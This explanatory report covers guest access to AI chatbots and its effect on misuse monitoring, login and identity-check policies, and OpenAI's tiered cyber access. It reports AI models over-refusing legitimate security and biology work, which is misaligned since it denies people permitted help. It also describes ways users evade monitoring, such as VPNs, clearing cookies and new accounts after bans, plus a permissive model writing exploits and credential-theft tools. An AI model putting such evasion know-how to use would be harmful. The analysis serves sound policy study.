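# AI assistants without a login: what accountless access does to misuse monitoring

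## What access without an account is, and what the provider still sees

AI assistants are chatbots that use large language models to answer questions, write text and carry out tasks. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Most offer accounts, which hold a user's past conversations, settings and any paid subscription, but some also answer people who never sign in. Accountless access means using an assistant without signing in, so that the provider holds no lasting record tied to an identifier the user chose. It is also called guest mode, which the consultant Januschewsky (2026) defines in *ChatGPT kostenlos ohne Anmeldung* as chatting without an account, usually with a smaller model, tighter limits and no saved history.

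Accounts also help providers deal with misuse. If one account asks for help with phishing emails every day for a month, the provider can notice the pattern, warn the user and close the account. A visitor who never signs in leaves less of a record. People disagree about how to respond. Some favour open access with fewer features, some want a login for everyone, some would require stronger proof of identity for riskier requests, and some would issue cryptographic tokens that let people prove they may use a service without giving a name. Much of this disagreement depends on how much a provider can still see when nobody signs in.

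### How signed-out access spread

OpenAI began opening ChatGPT to signed-out visitors on 1 April 2024. The company said in *Start using ChatGPT instantly* (2024) that it wanted to reach people who were curious about AI but had not wanted to set up an account. It also added safeguards for these visitors, "such as blocking prompts and generations in a wider range of categories". In *OpenAI*, a blog note on the launch, Willison identified the signed-out model as GPT-3.5 and noted that the company did not detail what the extra safeguards blocked.

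Google followed about a year later. *Gemini on the web can now be accessed without a Google account* (Payne, 2025) reported the change on 19 March 2025. According to 9to5Google, visitors could use Gemini 2.0 Flash without logging in, but still needed an account for newer models, file uploads, chat history and the Android app.

OpenAI meanwhile gave guests more features, though usually after everyone else. ChatGPT's web search reached paying subscribers on 31 October 2024, free account holders on 16 December, and people without an account on 5 February 2025 (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026, *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*). In spring 2026 guests also began to see advertising. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT ads have begun showing up for logged out users* linked the change to advertisers who could not find enough ad space to spend their budgets. Guests now bring in some revenue, which gives OpenAI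 a commercial reason to keep serving them.

Microsoft, by contrast, now requires Copilot users to log in. Its *Navigating Copilot* used to describe a limited version that worked without a Microsoft account. In *Guest mode*, a post on the company's forum, one user asked whether that option had been removed deliberately or had disappeared because of a bug. The removal was deliberate. "Going forward we are requiring all Copilot users to login," a Microsoft product manager says in Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Forcing Copilot Users To Login But Not For Copilot Search Answers* (31 August 2026). The manager gave no reason, so the decision is not evidence that guests had been causing problems for Microsoft.

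### What guests can do in late 2026

Providers often change these terms, which also vary by country and device. The table shows the terms as of autumn 2026. The entries for ChatGPT and Gemini are based mainly on OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page* and Google's *Use Gemini Apps*. The entries for Perplexity, a search assistant, and Duck.ai, a DuckDuckGo service that relays questions to other companies' models, come from TechTactician's *6 Best AI Chat Tools You Can Use Without Signing Up (2026)*, a hands-on guide that its author rechecked on 28 September.

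| Service | Login demanded? | Model for guests | Files and images | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Not usually; depends on location and network | No choice; OpenAI does not name it | Can upload images, but not other files; no image generation | One chat at a time, for the current browser session |
| Gemini | Not on the web in most cases; yes in the Android app | No choice | No uploads, no image generation | None |
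| Copilot | Yes; answers inside Bing search are exempt | None | None | None |
| Perplexity | No, for web search with sources | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Grok | Unclear | Unclear | Image generation limited to paying subscribers in January 2026 | Unclear |
| Claude | Yes | None | None | None |
| Duck.ai | No; a daily limit applies | Choice of several | Can upload images and PDFs and generate images | Recent chats, on the user's own device |

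OpenAI does not say which model ChatGPT guests use, but its *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* rules out GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model for paying customers. Free account holders get the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, so guests probably get Luna or something weaker. In September, the site's front page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, invited visitors to log in to create images or upload files. TechTactician found that guests could upload images but no other kind of file.

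The same guide still names Copilot as the service with the most features for guests, a month after Microsoft announced its login rule. The table follows Microsoft's statement because it is better evidence.

When Grok's website launched, Chrome Unboxed described signing in with an X account, a Google account or an email address, and implied that this was optional. Whether guests can still chat there is unclear. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that xAI had restricted image generation to paying subscribers. Anthropic has required an account for Claude since it opened the chatbot to the public in 2023.

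A service that admits guests may still turn some of them away. OpenAI warns that access varies by location or network, so some visitors must log in or sign up before they can send a message. Gemini's website did something similar when Google first opened it to guests. Tom's Guide's *You can now use Google Gemini without an account* reports that a login prompt kept appearing until the reporter connected through a VPN, which routes traffic through another computer so that websites see a different network address. One reporter's experience is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a system that decides partly by where a request comes from.

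### What a provider sees when nobody signs in

Linking means recognising that separate requests or conversations came from the same user. A persistent identifier is any label that lets a provider do this, such as an account, a phone number or a cookie. Attribution means working out which person or organisation that user is. A provider can often link a guest's requests without being able to attribute them.

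Every browser request comes from an IP address, which the website needs in order to reply and which shows roughly where the user's network is. The request also includes headers, short lines of technical data that describe the browser and its language settings. The site can store a cookie, a small file that the browser sends back on later visits.

| Signal | What it tells the provider | How long it can link one visitor's requests |
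|---|---|---|
| IP address | The network in use and a rough location | Often days to months on a home connection; a VPN or a new network changes it at once |
| Cookie | That the same browser has come back | Until it expires or the user clears it; a private window starts afresh |
| Browser and device traits | Browser version, operating system, language, screen size | Until the user updates or changes the device; many people share the same traits |
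| Timing | When messages arrive and how fast | Mostly within one session |
| The text itself | Topic, language, writing style, any names or details the user types | As long as the provider keeps it |

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) gives an example of such records. It draws on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free use of a chatbot in return for letting researchers collect their chats anonymously. For each conversation, the researchers logged the time, the country and state, the request header, the results of automated moderation and a hashed IP address. A hash is a string of characters computed from the original address, and the same address always gives the same string if the method stays fixed. Visits from one address can therefore be linked even though the data never includes the address itself, but attributing them to a person is harder.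 The country field alone was enough to identify 37,845 Australian conversations. The paper still treats the collection as sensitive and reports only overall patterns.

Commercial services keep similar records. TechTactician notes that several sites count a guest's messages with cookies or other browser data, so clearing that data may reset the message limit. Google can associate signed-out search activity with a browser or device. NVIDIA lets visitors try models without a login, but it records what they type and the models' answers, and logs usage to watch for fraud and abuse. OpenAI uses the browser to store a guest's choice about whether it may train on their chats, so it tells guests to check the setting again after clearing their browser data or switching devices.

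Messages within one conversation are the easiest to link. Shi and colleagues worked out from records of web traffic that ChatGPT's website gives each conversation its own identifier and sends guests' messages to a different server path from those of signed-in users. It is hard to link a guest's conversations from different days once the cookie is gone and the network has changed.

A proxy service removes most of this. When someone uses Duck.ai, DuckDuckGo forwards their question to the company that runs the model. According to TechTactician, DuckDuckGo says that it first strips out the IP address and other identifying data, and that it does not store prompts or answers on its own servers. The company running the model receives the text from DuckDuckGo's computers, mixed in with many other people's questions. It can check each message for dangerous content, but it has little way to connect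 two messages unless the text itself identifies the user. It must also delete prompts and answers straight after replying, with limited exceptions that include safety. DuckDuckGo still has to receive the user's connection to send back a reply, and it has some means of applying a daily limit. The proxy therefore shifts the place where messages could be linked from the company that runs the model to DuckDuckGo, which says it keeps no record of them.

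Other intermediaries make weaker promises, or none. Januschewsky describes "wrappers", sites and apps that present another company's model under their own name. He warns that people who search for a chatbot without a login, often out of caution, end up on the wrong sites. A wrapper's users can all look like one customer to the model's provider, unless the wrapper passes on a label for each user.

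### How monitoring works, step by step

Misuse monitoring usually runs from checking a single message to investigating a person or group. The later steps depend more on knowing that several requests came from the same source.

1. Request-level safeguard. The provider checks one message or conversation alone. The model may refuse, or a classifier, a separate program that scores text for forbidden content, may block the prompt or the reply. This step needs no persistent identifier.
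2. Flag. Software marks a conversation that looks like misuse so that someone can examine it. A flag needs no persistent identifier either, since it can attach to the conversation. WildChat's moderation results work this way.
3. Review. A person or another program reads the flagged conversation and judges it. One conversation needs no persistent identifier. A reviewer who wants to see what the same user asked last week does need one.
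4. Account-level enforcement. The provider warns, restricts or bans an account because of what it has done over time. This step needs a persistent identifier.
5. Investigation. Staff link related requests, look for other accounts that belong to the same group, and try to establish who is behind them. Linking across conversations needs a persistent identifier or a good substitute, and attribution needs evidence about a real person as well.

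Guests go through the early steps much as account holders do. OpenAI describes the protections for GPT-5.6 as training that shapes the model's behaviour, plus real-time checks and monitoring, and says that some higher-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity may be refused or checked further. On ChatGPT's front page, OpenAI tells visitors that it may review their chats, but it mentions this in connection with improving its models, not catching abuse. The wider blocks of 2024 also belong to this early stage. They may have been meant to compensate for weaker enforcement later on, since a provider that cannot easily ban a guest has more reason to refuse a doubtful request, but OpenAI never gave that explanation.

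Access with and without an account differs in how the provider can enforce its rules. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* describes enforcement for organisations' accounts. Forbidden conduct includes extracting data automatically, sharing login details and reselling access. OpenAI may restrict a user temporarily, tells the user when it does so, and restores access if it finds no violation. Each of these steps relies on the user having an account.

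A provider can act against a guest only through a cookie, a set of device traits or a network address. Some users can delete a cookie in seconds. Blocking an address lasts longer but may shut out everyone else at the same school, office or mobile carrier. Asking visitors from a suspicious network to log in is milder, since ordinary users can continue by creating an account. ChatGPT's login prompts could serve this purpose, though OpenAI does not say whether misuse triggers them.

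### Four conditions people call anonymous

Arguments about logins often run together four conditions that give a provider, or the public, very different amounts of information.

An accountless user has not signed in, but the provider may still recognise the browser for a while, and the user may type their own name into the chat.

A pseudonymous account gives a user a stable label, but the provider has not established who the user is. Most ordinary accounts are pseudonymous. In September 2026 ChatGPT's login page, OpenAI's *Get started*, let people continue with Google, Apple or a phone number, and it also offered a button marked "Try it first". A phone number can help an investigator, but nobody has checked it against a passport. An account may establish even less. Common Sense Media's *Grok by xAI* found that Grok's sign-up asked only for a self-reported birthdate, so children could easily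 join without a parent's permission.

A provider can still learn a lot from a pseudonymous account, because the account accumulates a record of behaviour. An example from outside misuse monitoring is OpenAI's advertising, which excludes accounts the company believes belong to minors. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* lists what the company uses to predict age: the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, the usual times of use, patterns of use over time and the topics the user discusses. OpenAI can use all of these without an identity document, but most require a history. Guests have little or no history, so OpenAI shows them only ads suitable for all ages.

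A user with a verified identity has shown the provider, or a company working for it, evidence such as a government ID and a live selfie. The user's name can still be kept from other people. Paying by card falls between a pseudonymous account and a verified identity, because the card can be traced to a bank that knows who the customer is, even if the AI company hasn't checked.

The remaining condition is being named in public, as on a social network that requires real names. This hardly arises in a private chat with an assistant, which has no audience. Evidence about real-name rules therefore needs care when applied to logins, because those rules change what other users can see as well as what the company knows.

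Google offers temporary chats in Gemini only to people signed in with a personal account. These chats can be mistaken for guest use because they don't appear in the user's recent chats or activity record.

### How much use is signed out

Few figures on guest use have been published. The most useful one comes from Shi and colleagues, who studied browsing records from Comscore, a firm that tracks web use on a panel of American households' desktop computers. They could count messages from guests and signed-in users separately because ChatGPT's website handled the two differently. In July 2025 they recorded 31,320 messages from guests and 184,030 from signed-in users, so guests sent about 14.5 percent of the total.

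That figure covers one month, in one country, on desktop computers only. It also depends on the paper's interpretation of an undocumented part of ChatGPT's website, which the records covered well only in July. Including phones could lower the guests' share considerably, because people who use an app may stay signed in for months. So 14.5 percent is better treated as a sign that guest traffic is substantial than as a worldwide estimate.

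Guests may make up a larger share of people than of messages. In a smaller, steadier group of households from the same panel, about 26 percent of those that visited ChatGPT in July 2025 sent requests through the guest route for messages, and about 66 percent used the signed-in route. These percentages include some preparatory requests made without anyone sending a message, and a household can count toward both. New features can also increase guest use. After OpenAI opened web search to everyone in February 2025, households that had previously used ChatGPT only as guests increased their use by 0.117 sessions a week relative to a comparison group of Gemini users, or about one extra session every two months.

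The main studies of what people do with ChatGPT leave out logged-out use. The largest early one was a 2025 working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* presented it as the most comprehensive study of consumer use and cited 700 million weekly users. But the messages studied came from logged-in adults on consumer plans, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI. The 700 million figure does seem to include guests, since another summary, *What do people actually use ChatGPT for*, reports OpenAI's admission that it may have counted some logged-out people more than once because they used several devices.

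OpenAI's newer dataset, *Signals individual data*, also leaves out guests. Updated in October 2026, it covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026, but only from Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts. Outsiders therefore cannot use either dataset to learn whether guests and account holders ask for different things, or whether guests misuse the service more often.

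## The case for open access and the case for a login

Without public data on guests, nobody outside the companies can settle the argument over logins by counting abuses, so both sides reason from how monitoring works and from experience on older websites. The companies do not clearly favor one side either. OpenAI admits guests but builds much of its enforcement around accounts.

### Letting people in without an account

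The simplest argument for open access is that it reaches more people. OpenAI described making its tools "broadly available" as core to its mission when it dropped the sign-up requirement. Google presents signing in to Gemini as a way to get more features and save one's activity, so a person with a single question may not need an account. Other people would register but can't. Anthropic's *Verify your phone number* explains that anyone opening a Claude account must receive a text message on a number from a supported location, which stops people who have no phone or live in an unsupported country.

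Privacy matters most for questions about health, law and politics. Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, argued that people tell AI increasingly personal things, and that these conversations deserve the same protection as talks with a doctor or lawyer. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted that protection for users in general and was not defending guest access. But until the law provides it, someone worried about a symptom or an arrest can protect themselves a little by asking without an account. Friedman and Resnick (2001) made the main theoretical argument for lasting identities in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, but even they accepted that online support forums for diseases such as AIDS could not function without some guarantee of anonymity.

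Digital-rights groups have argued for open access mostly by opposing age checks. The first version of the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill, would have required AI chatbots to verify every user's age. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) replied that this would cut off dissidents, undocumented people and survivors of abuse, who avoid systems that force them to disclose their identity. Lawmakers later narrowed the bill to "AI companions", which simulate emotional relationships. EFF then added that millions of Americans have no current government ID or account at a major bank, and that others may give up a service rather than submit to a check. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), ITIF, a technology policy think tank outside the civil-liberties movement, also advises against age checks for all users and prefers targeted safeguards.

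An ordinary login requires much less than an ID check, so these objections apply only partly. They apply most strongly where the login uses a phone number or a long-held Google account, since either can lead back to a named person. Another worry is that logins will lead to ID checks, since a company or a government can add one fairly easily once everyone has an account. Jibran Ludwig of the campaign group Fight for the Future, quoted by Nolan Brown, called the GUARD Act "a Trojan horse for universal online ID checks".

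A related argument is that nobody can steal or subpoena a record that doesn't exist. EFF points out that hackers have repeatedly breached the outside firms that collect identity documents for age checks. DuckDuckGo designed Duck.ai to keep as little as possible, and *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?* describes how the company still learns what people use the service for. Its servers match each prompt to a similar one in a public dataset, keep the public prompt and discard their representation of the user's prompt. They also sort a random sample of messages into about 40 broad topics, then discard the messages. This can show that many people want coding help, but not that one person has asked for forty phishing emails, because DuckDuckGo deliberately stores nothing that would connect one message to another.

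The argument about stored data is weaker for the guest modes that AI companies run themselves. OpenAI may train on guests' chats unless they opt out, so the text can remain after the visit even though it isn't saved to an account.

Supporters of open access also note that many safeguards work whether or not a user logs in. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. On Duck.ai, an outside moderation firm scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material without receiving the user's IP address. DuckDuckGo says flagged files are kept and sent to the authorities. The scan can therefore detect this material without identifying the user, although investigators would surely want to know who uploaded it.

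A provider can also decide how much to offer people it doesn't know. Duck.ai's free models include Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol come only with its most expensive plan. The provider can adjust the terms later, too. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is now available to everyone without an account*, OpenAI said at the 2024 launch that it would monitor signed-out use and might add restrictions based on what it saw. Holding back stronger models makes most sense for rare, severe harms that require unusual skill, such as attacks on well-defended networks. It does much less to prevent everyday fraud, since a small model can write a convincing scam email.

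### Where people might go instead

The substitution argument against requiring a login is that some visitors may switch to a less monitored alternative instead of signing up or giving up. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. No company receives the messages sent to a downloaded model, so no company can block, flag or review them. A guest's messages on ChatGPT pass through OpenAI's classifiers, so a login rule that drove the guest to a downloaded model would reduce oversight.

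Moving to such a model no longer takes much skill. Two of Duck.ai's free models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, are open-weight models hosted by the company Tinfoil. They run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that the machine's operator can't look into. DuckDuckGo labels them "zero provider visibility" because Tinfoil can't see the prompt or the answer. DuckDuckGo also advertises Duck.ai as "account-less", so someone who dislikes logins can use a model whose host can't read the conversation, without downloading anything.

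Nobody seems to have measured how many people would switch to an unmonitored model if ChatGPT required a login, and the answer probably varies by type of user. Someone who wants a recipe will probably log in or use a search engine. Someone planning a serious crime already has a reason to prefer an unmonitored model, whatever ChatGPT's login policy is. The policy matters most for people in between, who misuse whichever tool is easiest to reach. A login page might send some of them elsewhere, but the extra trouble might also make them drop the idea.

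The substitution argument is also hard to combine with the argument from reduced features. If the guest version is too weak to help with anything serious, a provider loses little by no longer seeing what guests do, while any version strong enough to be worth watching is also strong enough to be worth misusing. Supporters of open access can reply that guest traffic still helps a provider notice new scams and new ways around its safeguards. That is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than saying that logins make the world less safe.

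Intermediaries complicate both cases. Anthropic requires an account and a phone number on its own site, but anyone can use Claude Haiku 5.5 through Duck.ai without either. A universal login requirement would have to cover companies that resell or relay a model as well as its maker. Otherwise, the people most determined to avoid accounts would go through those companies.

### What a login adds

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* states the opposing principle: "Being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it." Anthropic wrote this to explain ID checks, which go well beyond a login, but people who favour accounts for everyone reason from a similar principle.

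Supporters of a login mainly argue that accounts let reviewers link conversations. As OpenAI explains, a message can look harmless alone while a pattern across conversations suggests something more concerning. Suppose a user asks one week when a local politician holds public meetings, and the next week how quickly police reach that building. A reviewer can see both questions if the user has an account, but if a guest asks them from two different browsers, each will probably pass as ordinary curiosity.

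An account also gives the provider something to ban. When OpenAI finds a serious violation, it may disable the account, close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Losing an account hurts most when it holds things the user wants to keep, such as old conversations or a paid plan, which a guest doesn't have.

Accounts can also make enforcement fairer. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as a chance for users to review their activity before OpenAI restricts or permanently closes their account. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says that penalties depend partly on past and repeat violations, and that the company may give users its reasons. Users who think OpenAI is wrong can appeal, and OpenAI asks for their user ID when they appeal a warning. Anthropic also asks banned users for their account information when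 they appeal.

Guests get very little of this. If a service blocks a guest's network address, the guest can't point to a clean record, and the provider has nowhere to send an explanation. A provider that can't easily ban guests also has more reason to refuse their requests, so some lawful users might get more freedom with an account than without one.

Protections for minors depend even more on accounts. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains how a parent can link an account to a teenager's, then set quiet hours, turn off features and be notified if trained reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a further check that estimates age from signals attached to an account. A teenager can avoid all this by not signing in, as the British online-safety organisation Internet Matters warns parents in *ChatGPT parental controls*.

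Requiring a login would close that route, but Consumer Reports points out that a teenager can also sign up again with a different email address. An alternative that doesn't need accounts is to give every guest the under-18 experience, which OpenAI uses by default when it has incomplete information about someone's age, according to its *Building towards age prediction*. This would shield children from some content, but it would also treat adult guests like teenagers. It could not alert a parent, since a guest has no linked parent.

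### Cheap pseudonyms, worked through

Bans and warnings only deter people who care about what happens to their account. Friedman and Resnick examined what happens on auction sites, on game servers and in support groups when people can replace an identity for free. In one case they cite, a woman invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online group. When the members found out and chased her away, she joined other groups and told new stories.

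Their model is a game in which players meet in random pairs each round. Each player either cooperates or cheats, and the table shows what that player earns in the round.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A player who cooperates earns | 1 | −1 |
| A player who cheats earns | 2 | 0 |

Cheating earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Concern for later rounds might deter it, because everyone can look up how each name has behaved. Suppose that after every round 10 percent of players leave for good and the same number of newcomers arrive, so a player stays for ten rounds on average.

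When names are permanent, players cooperate with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 point now. There is a 90 percent chance that the cheat is still playing in the next round, when the new partner retaliates and the cheat loses 2 points by scoring −1 instead of 1. The expected loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points, which is more than the 1 point gained, so players do better by cooperating, and everyone can go on earning 1 point a round.

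If players can change names freely, a cheat can take the extra point, drop the name and return as a newcomer. Under the old rule people cooperate with newcomers, so the cheat avoids punishment. Someone who does this every round earns 2 points a round for as long as other people keep cooperating. But the others have the same incentive to cheat, so cooperation breaks down.

One repair is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway and gain established status by doing so. Returning under a new name now costs something:

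1. In a round when dues apply, a returning cheat has a 90 percent chance of meeting an established player, and loses 2 points.
2. The other 10 percent of the time the cheat meets a newcomer, and loses 1 point, because an established player would have collected dues from that newcomer.
3. The average loss is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 points. The cheat has a 90 percent chance of still being in the game, which brings the expected loss to 1.71.
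4. To cancel out the 1 point gained by cheating, dues must apply in at least 1 ÷ 1.71 of all rounds, or about 58 percent.

Honest newcomers get poor treatment more than half the time when they meet established players, only because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Each time, the pair earns a total of 1 point instead of 2. Across all players, this reduces earnings by about 5 percent of what was possible. The loss is α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players replaced each round, so a turnover of 20 percent would raise it to about 11 percent. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better.

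A later paper, *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms*, reached a similar result by studying which strategies survive over time. Tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the partner's last move, fails against players who keep discarding their identities unless a new identity costs enough. Players who judge others by reputation can defeat these identity-changers only by rarely cooperating with strangers.

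The other remedy is to charge for names. A fee lets people trust newcomers from the start, but it is harder on the poor than on the rich. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones. The fee must exceed 100 to outweigh a 1-point gain for a wealthy player, but a poor player can expect to earn only about 10 points from the whole game and so stays out. Friedman and Resnick preferred a third option, an anonymous name that each person can obtain only once.

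An AI assistant differs from this game in that users mostly deal with a company and not with each other, the victim of misuse is often outside the service, and the company has to detect bad behaviour before it can record it. The company can also refuse a request outright. Friedman and Resnick recommend explicit, centrally enforced rules wherever possible and see reputation as a way to handle the rest, which leaves plenty of room for safeguards on individual requests.

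Still, guest modes already look like the dues in the game. A provider that can't tell a returning abuser from a curious first-time user gives both a weaker model and blocks more topics. Newcomers in the game eventually earn trust, but guests stay restricted because they never build up a record.

The model also supports a simple login less than it may seem to. If a new account requires only a new email address, it is a cheap pseudonym too. A ban deters users when replacing the account means getting another phone number or payment card, or losing years of saved work. None of this deters someone who wants a single dangerous answer and doesn't plan to return, because the punishments in the game all come in later rounds.

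### The facts in dispute

How much a login helps depends largely on how often misuse can be recognized from a single conversation. If most harmful requests look harmful straight away, a classifier can catch guests about as well as account holders, and a login adds little. A login matters much more if people often split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions across many conversations, because an account links them. OpenAI says that some risks only become clear over time, but it gives no figure for how many.

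It also matters whether limits and bans hold once people have accounts. A letter from OpenAI's head of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O’Leary, 2026) describes a discouraging example. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company had a system for detecting banned users who return, but OpenAI found this person's second account only after the name became public. One case can't show how often bans fail, but it does show that a banned person can return on a new account without being detected.

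An account can give investigators a lead, but it prevents harm only if the provider recognises the danger and someone acts in time. In the same case, OpenAI's reviewers had examined the first account and considered going to the police, but decided against it because they saw no credible and imminent plan. O'Leary writes that the company would now make the referral under its revised criteria.

The case against a login is that it would deter some lawful use. People disagree about how many visitors would leave at a login page, who they would be, and whether those who stayed would avoid sensitive questions. A login that stopped much abuse would be fairly easy to defend if it turned away one visitor in fifty, but much harder to defend if it turned away a third, particularly if those who left had the most to fear from being identified.

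## The case for identity checks that rise with the risk

Under tiered access, a provider requires stronger proof of identity for more capable or less restricted models, and little or none from someone who wants help with a recipe or a cover letter. Supporters can accept guest access for most uses. They want identity checks mainly for requests where the same answer would help both an attacker and a defender.

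Cybersecurity is the standard example. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code. The user may want to fix the code or break into a system that runs it. The request can be worded identically in either case, so a classifier that sees only the message has to treat both kinds of user alike.

Refusing both legitimate and malicious users blocks useful work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. Biologists had a similar problem. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent because they were catching too much legitimate work, but kept blocking dual-use topics such as virology and toxicology.

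### When knowing the user changes the answer

A calculation with invented numbers shows when an identity check is worth having. Suppose 10,000 people ask for the same piece of security help, of whom 9,900 are defenders and 100 are attackers. If 90 percent of the defenders and 5 percent of the attackers complete an identity check, 8,910 defenders and 5 attackers get help. Helping a defender does 1 unit of good. The table shows the good done minus the harm done, with refusing everyone scored as zero.

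| Harm from helping one attacker | No check | Check that 5% of attackers pass | Check that 50% of attackers pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | +8,900 | +8,860 | +8,410 |
| 1,000 units | −90,100 | +3,910 | −41,090 |
| 100,000 units | −9,990,100 | −491,090 | −4,991,090 |

When the possible harm is small, the provider does best by answering everyone, because the check turns away 990 defenders and prevents little. When the harm is enormous, even five attackers are too many, so the provider should refuse verified users as well. The check is useful only for the harms in the middle row, and only if it is much harder for attackers to pass than for defenders. If half the attackers can borrow or buy an identity, the provider is better off refusing everyone there too.

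The calculation leaves out what attackers do after a refusal. If they can get the same help from a downloadable model, refusing them prevents less harm, and the case for an identity check is weaker.

### OpenAI's tiers for cybersecurity work

OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. By May it had three levels, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed how answers differed between them.

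The first sample request was for a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. The flaw, already public, was in React, a popular tool for building websites. With default access, GPT-5.5 either flagged the chat or declined to write the exploit, and offered defensive help such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

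The next request was to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered to help check the user's own systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive option, built a tool to attack the site and tested it on a local server. OpenAI said it had trained this model mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so passing the stricter vetting mainly gave people more permission.

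In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced work such as developing exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compared them on a set of advanced requests, including ways to bypass a login or gain extra privileges on a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them by default and 2.0 percent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which came with Red access, completed 95.0 percent.

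Blue made so little difference because it removed only the separate filters around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol was also trained to refuse such requests, and it still refused them. OpenAI designed the test and chose the requests, so the percentages don't measure how Blue performs in everyday security work, which is what OpenAI recommends it for.

One of OpenAI's published examples shows how much the Red tier depends on vetting. The user asks for a Mac program that gets around the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. Either a security tester or a thief trying to take over someone's accounts might need this. GPT-5.6-Cyber complies, although nothing in the request shows who is asking or whether the Mac's owner has agreed.

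The current arrangement, as OpenAI describes it, depends on the model as well as the user's tier.

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except for some users in organisations approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
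| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

The same proof of identity unlocks less on newer models. A person with Blue access gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI may relax this over time, and it says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced on 5 November, has the strictest conditions.

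### What a person has to prove

An individual can apply only for Daybreak Blue. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The applicant signs in and takes out an eligible paid plan.
2. The applicant turns on Advanced Account Security, which needs two secure ways to sign in. At least one must be a physical security key that meets FIDO2, a standard for logging in with cryptographic keys instead of passwords.
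3. The applicant goes through an identity check and must be at least 18. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that Persona, an identity-checking company, handles this step. It involves a government ID and other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device.
4. OpenAI considers the intended use and other risk factors, and may still refuse.
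5. An approved user switches Daybreak on before making a request. Otherwise the standard safeguards apply.

OpenAI originally announced the hardware-key rule for 1 September 2026, but now says existing users had until 1 October to comply. Anyone who didn't could keep using ChatGPT with standard safeguards.

A hardware key addresses the objection that an attacker can steal an account after an honest person has verified it. The secret part of the key stays on the device, so a thief can't copy it through a fake login page. Verified accounts are more attractive targets than ordinary ones because they come with extra permissions. Biometric Update distinguishes between proving who someone is, which happens once, and protecting the account at every later login.

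OpenAI also makes users who have lost every registered key wait 48 hours to regain access with a saved recovery key. Support staff cannot bypass the process, which makes it harder for an attacker to talk an employee into handing over an account. But an honest user who loses every registered key and recovery key may lose the account for good.

A hardware key can't stop someone from lending a signed-in computer to a friend, and it may not help if malicious software controls a computer where the user is already signed in.

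### What an organisation has to prove

Organisations go through a separate process. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that the owner of a company's workspace must apply. Persona may then carry out a "Know Your Business" check, the company version of know your customer (KYC). OpenAI decides which tier the company qualifies for, and the owner chooses which employees or projects can use it.

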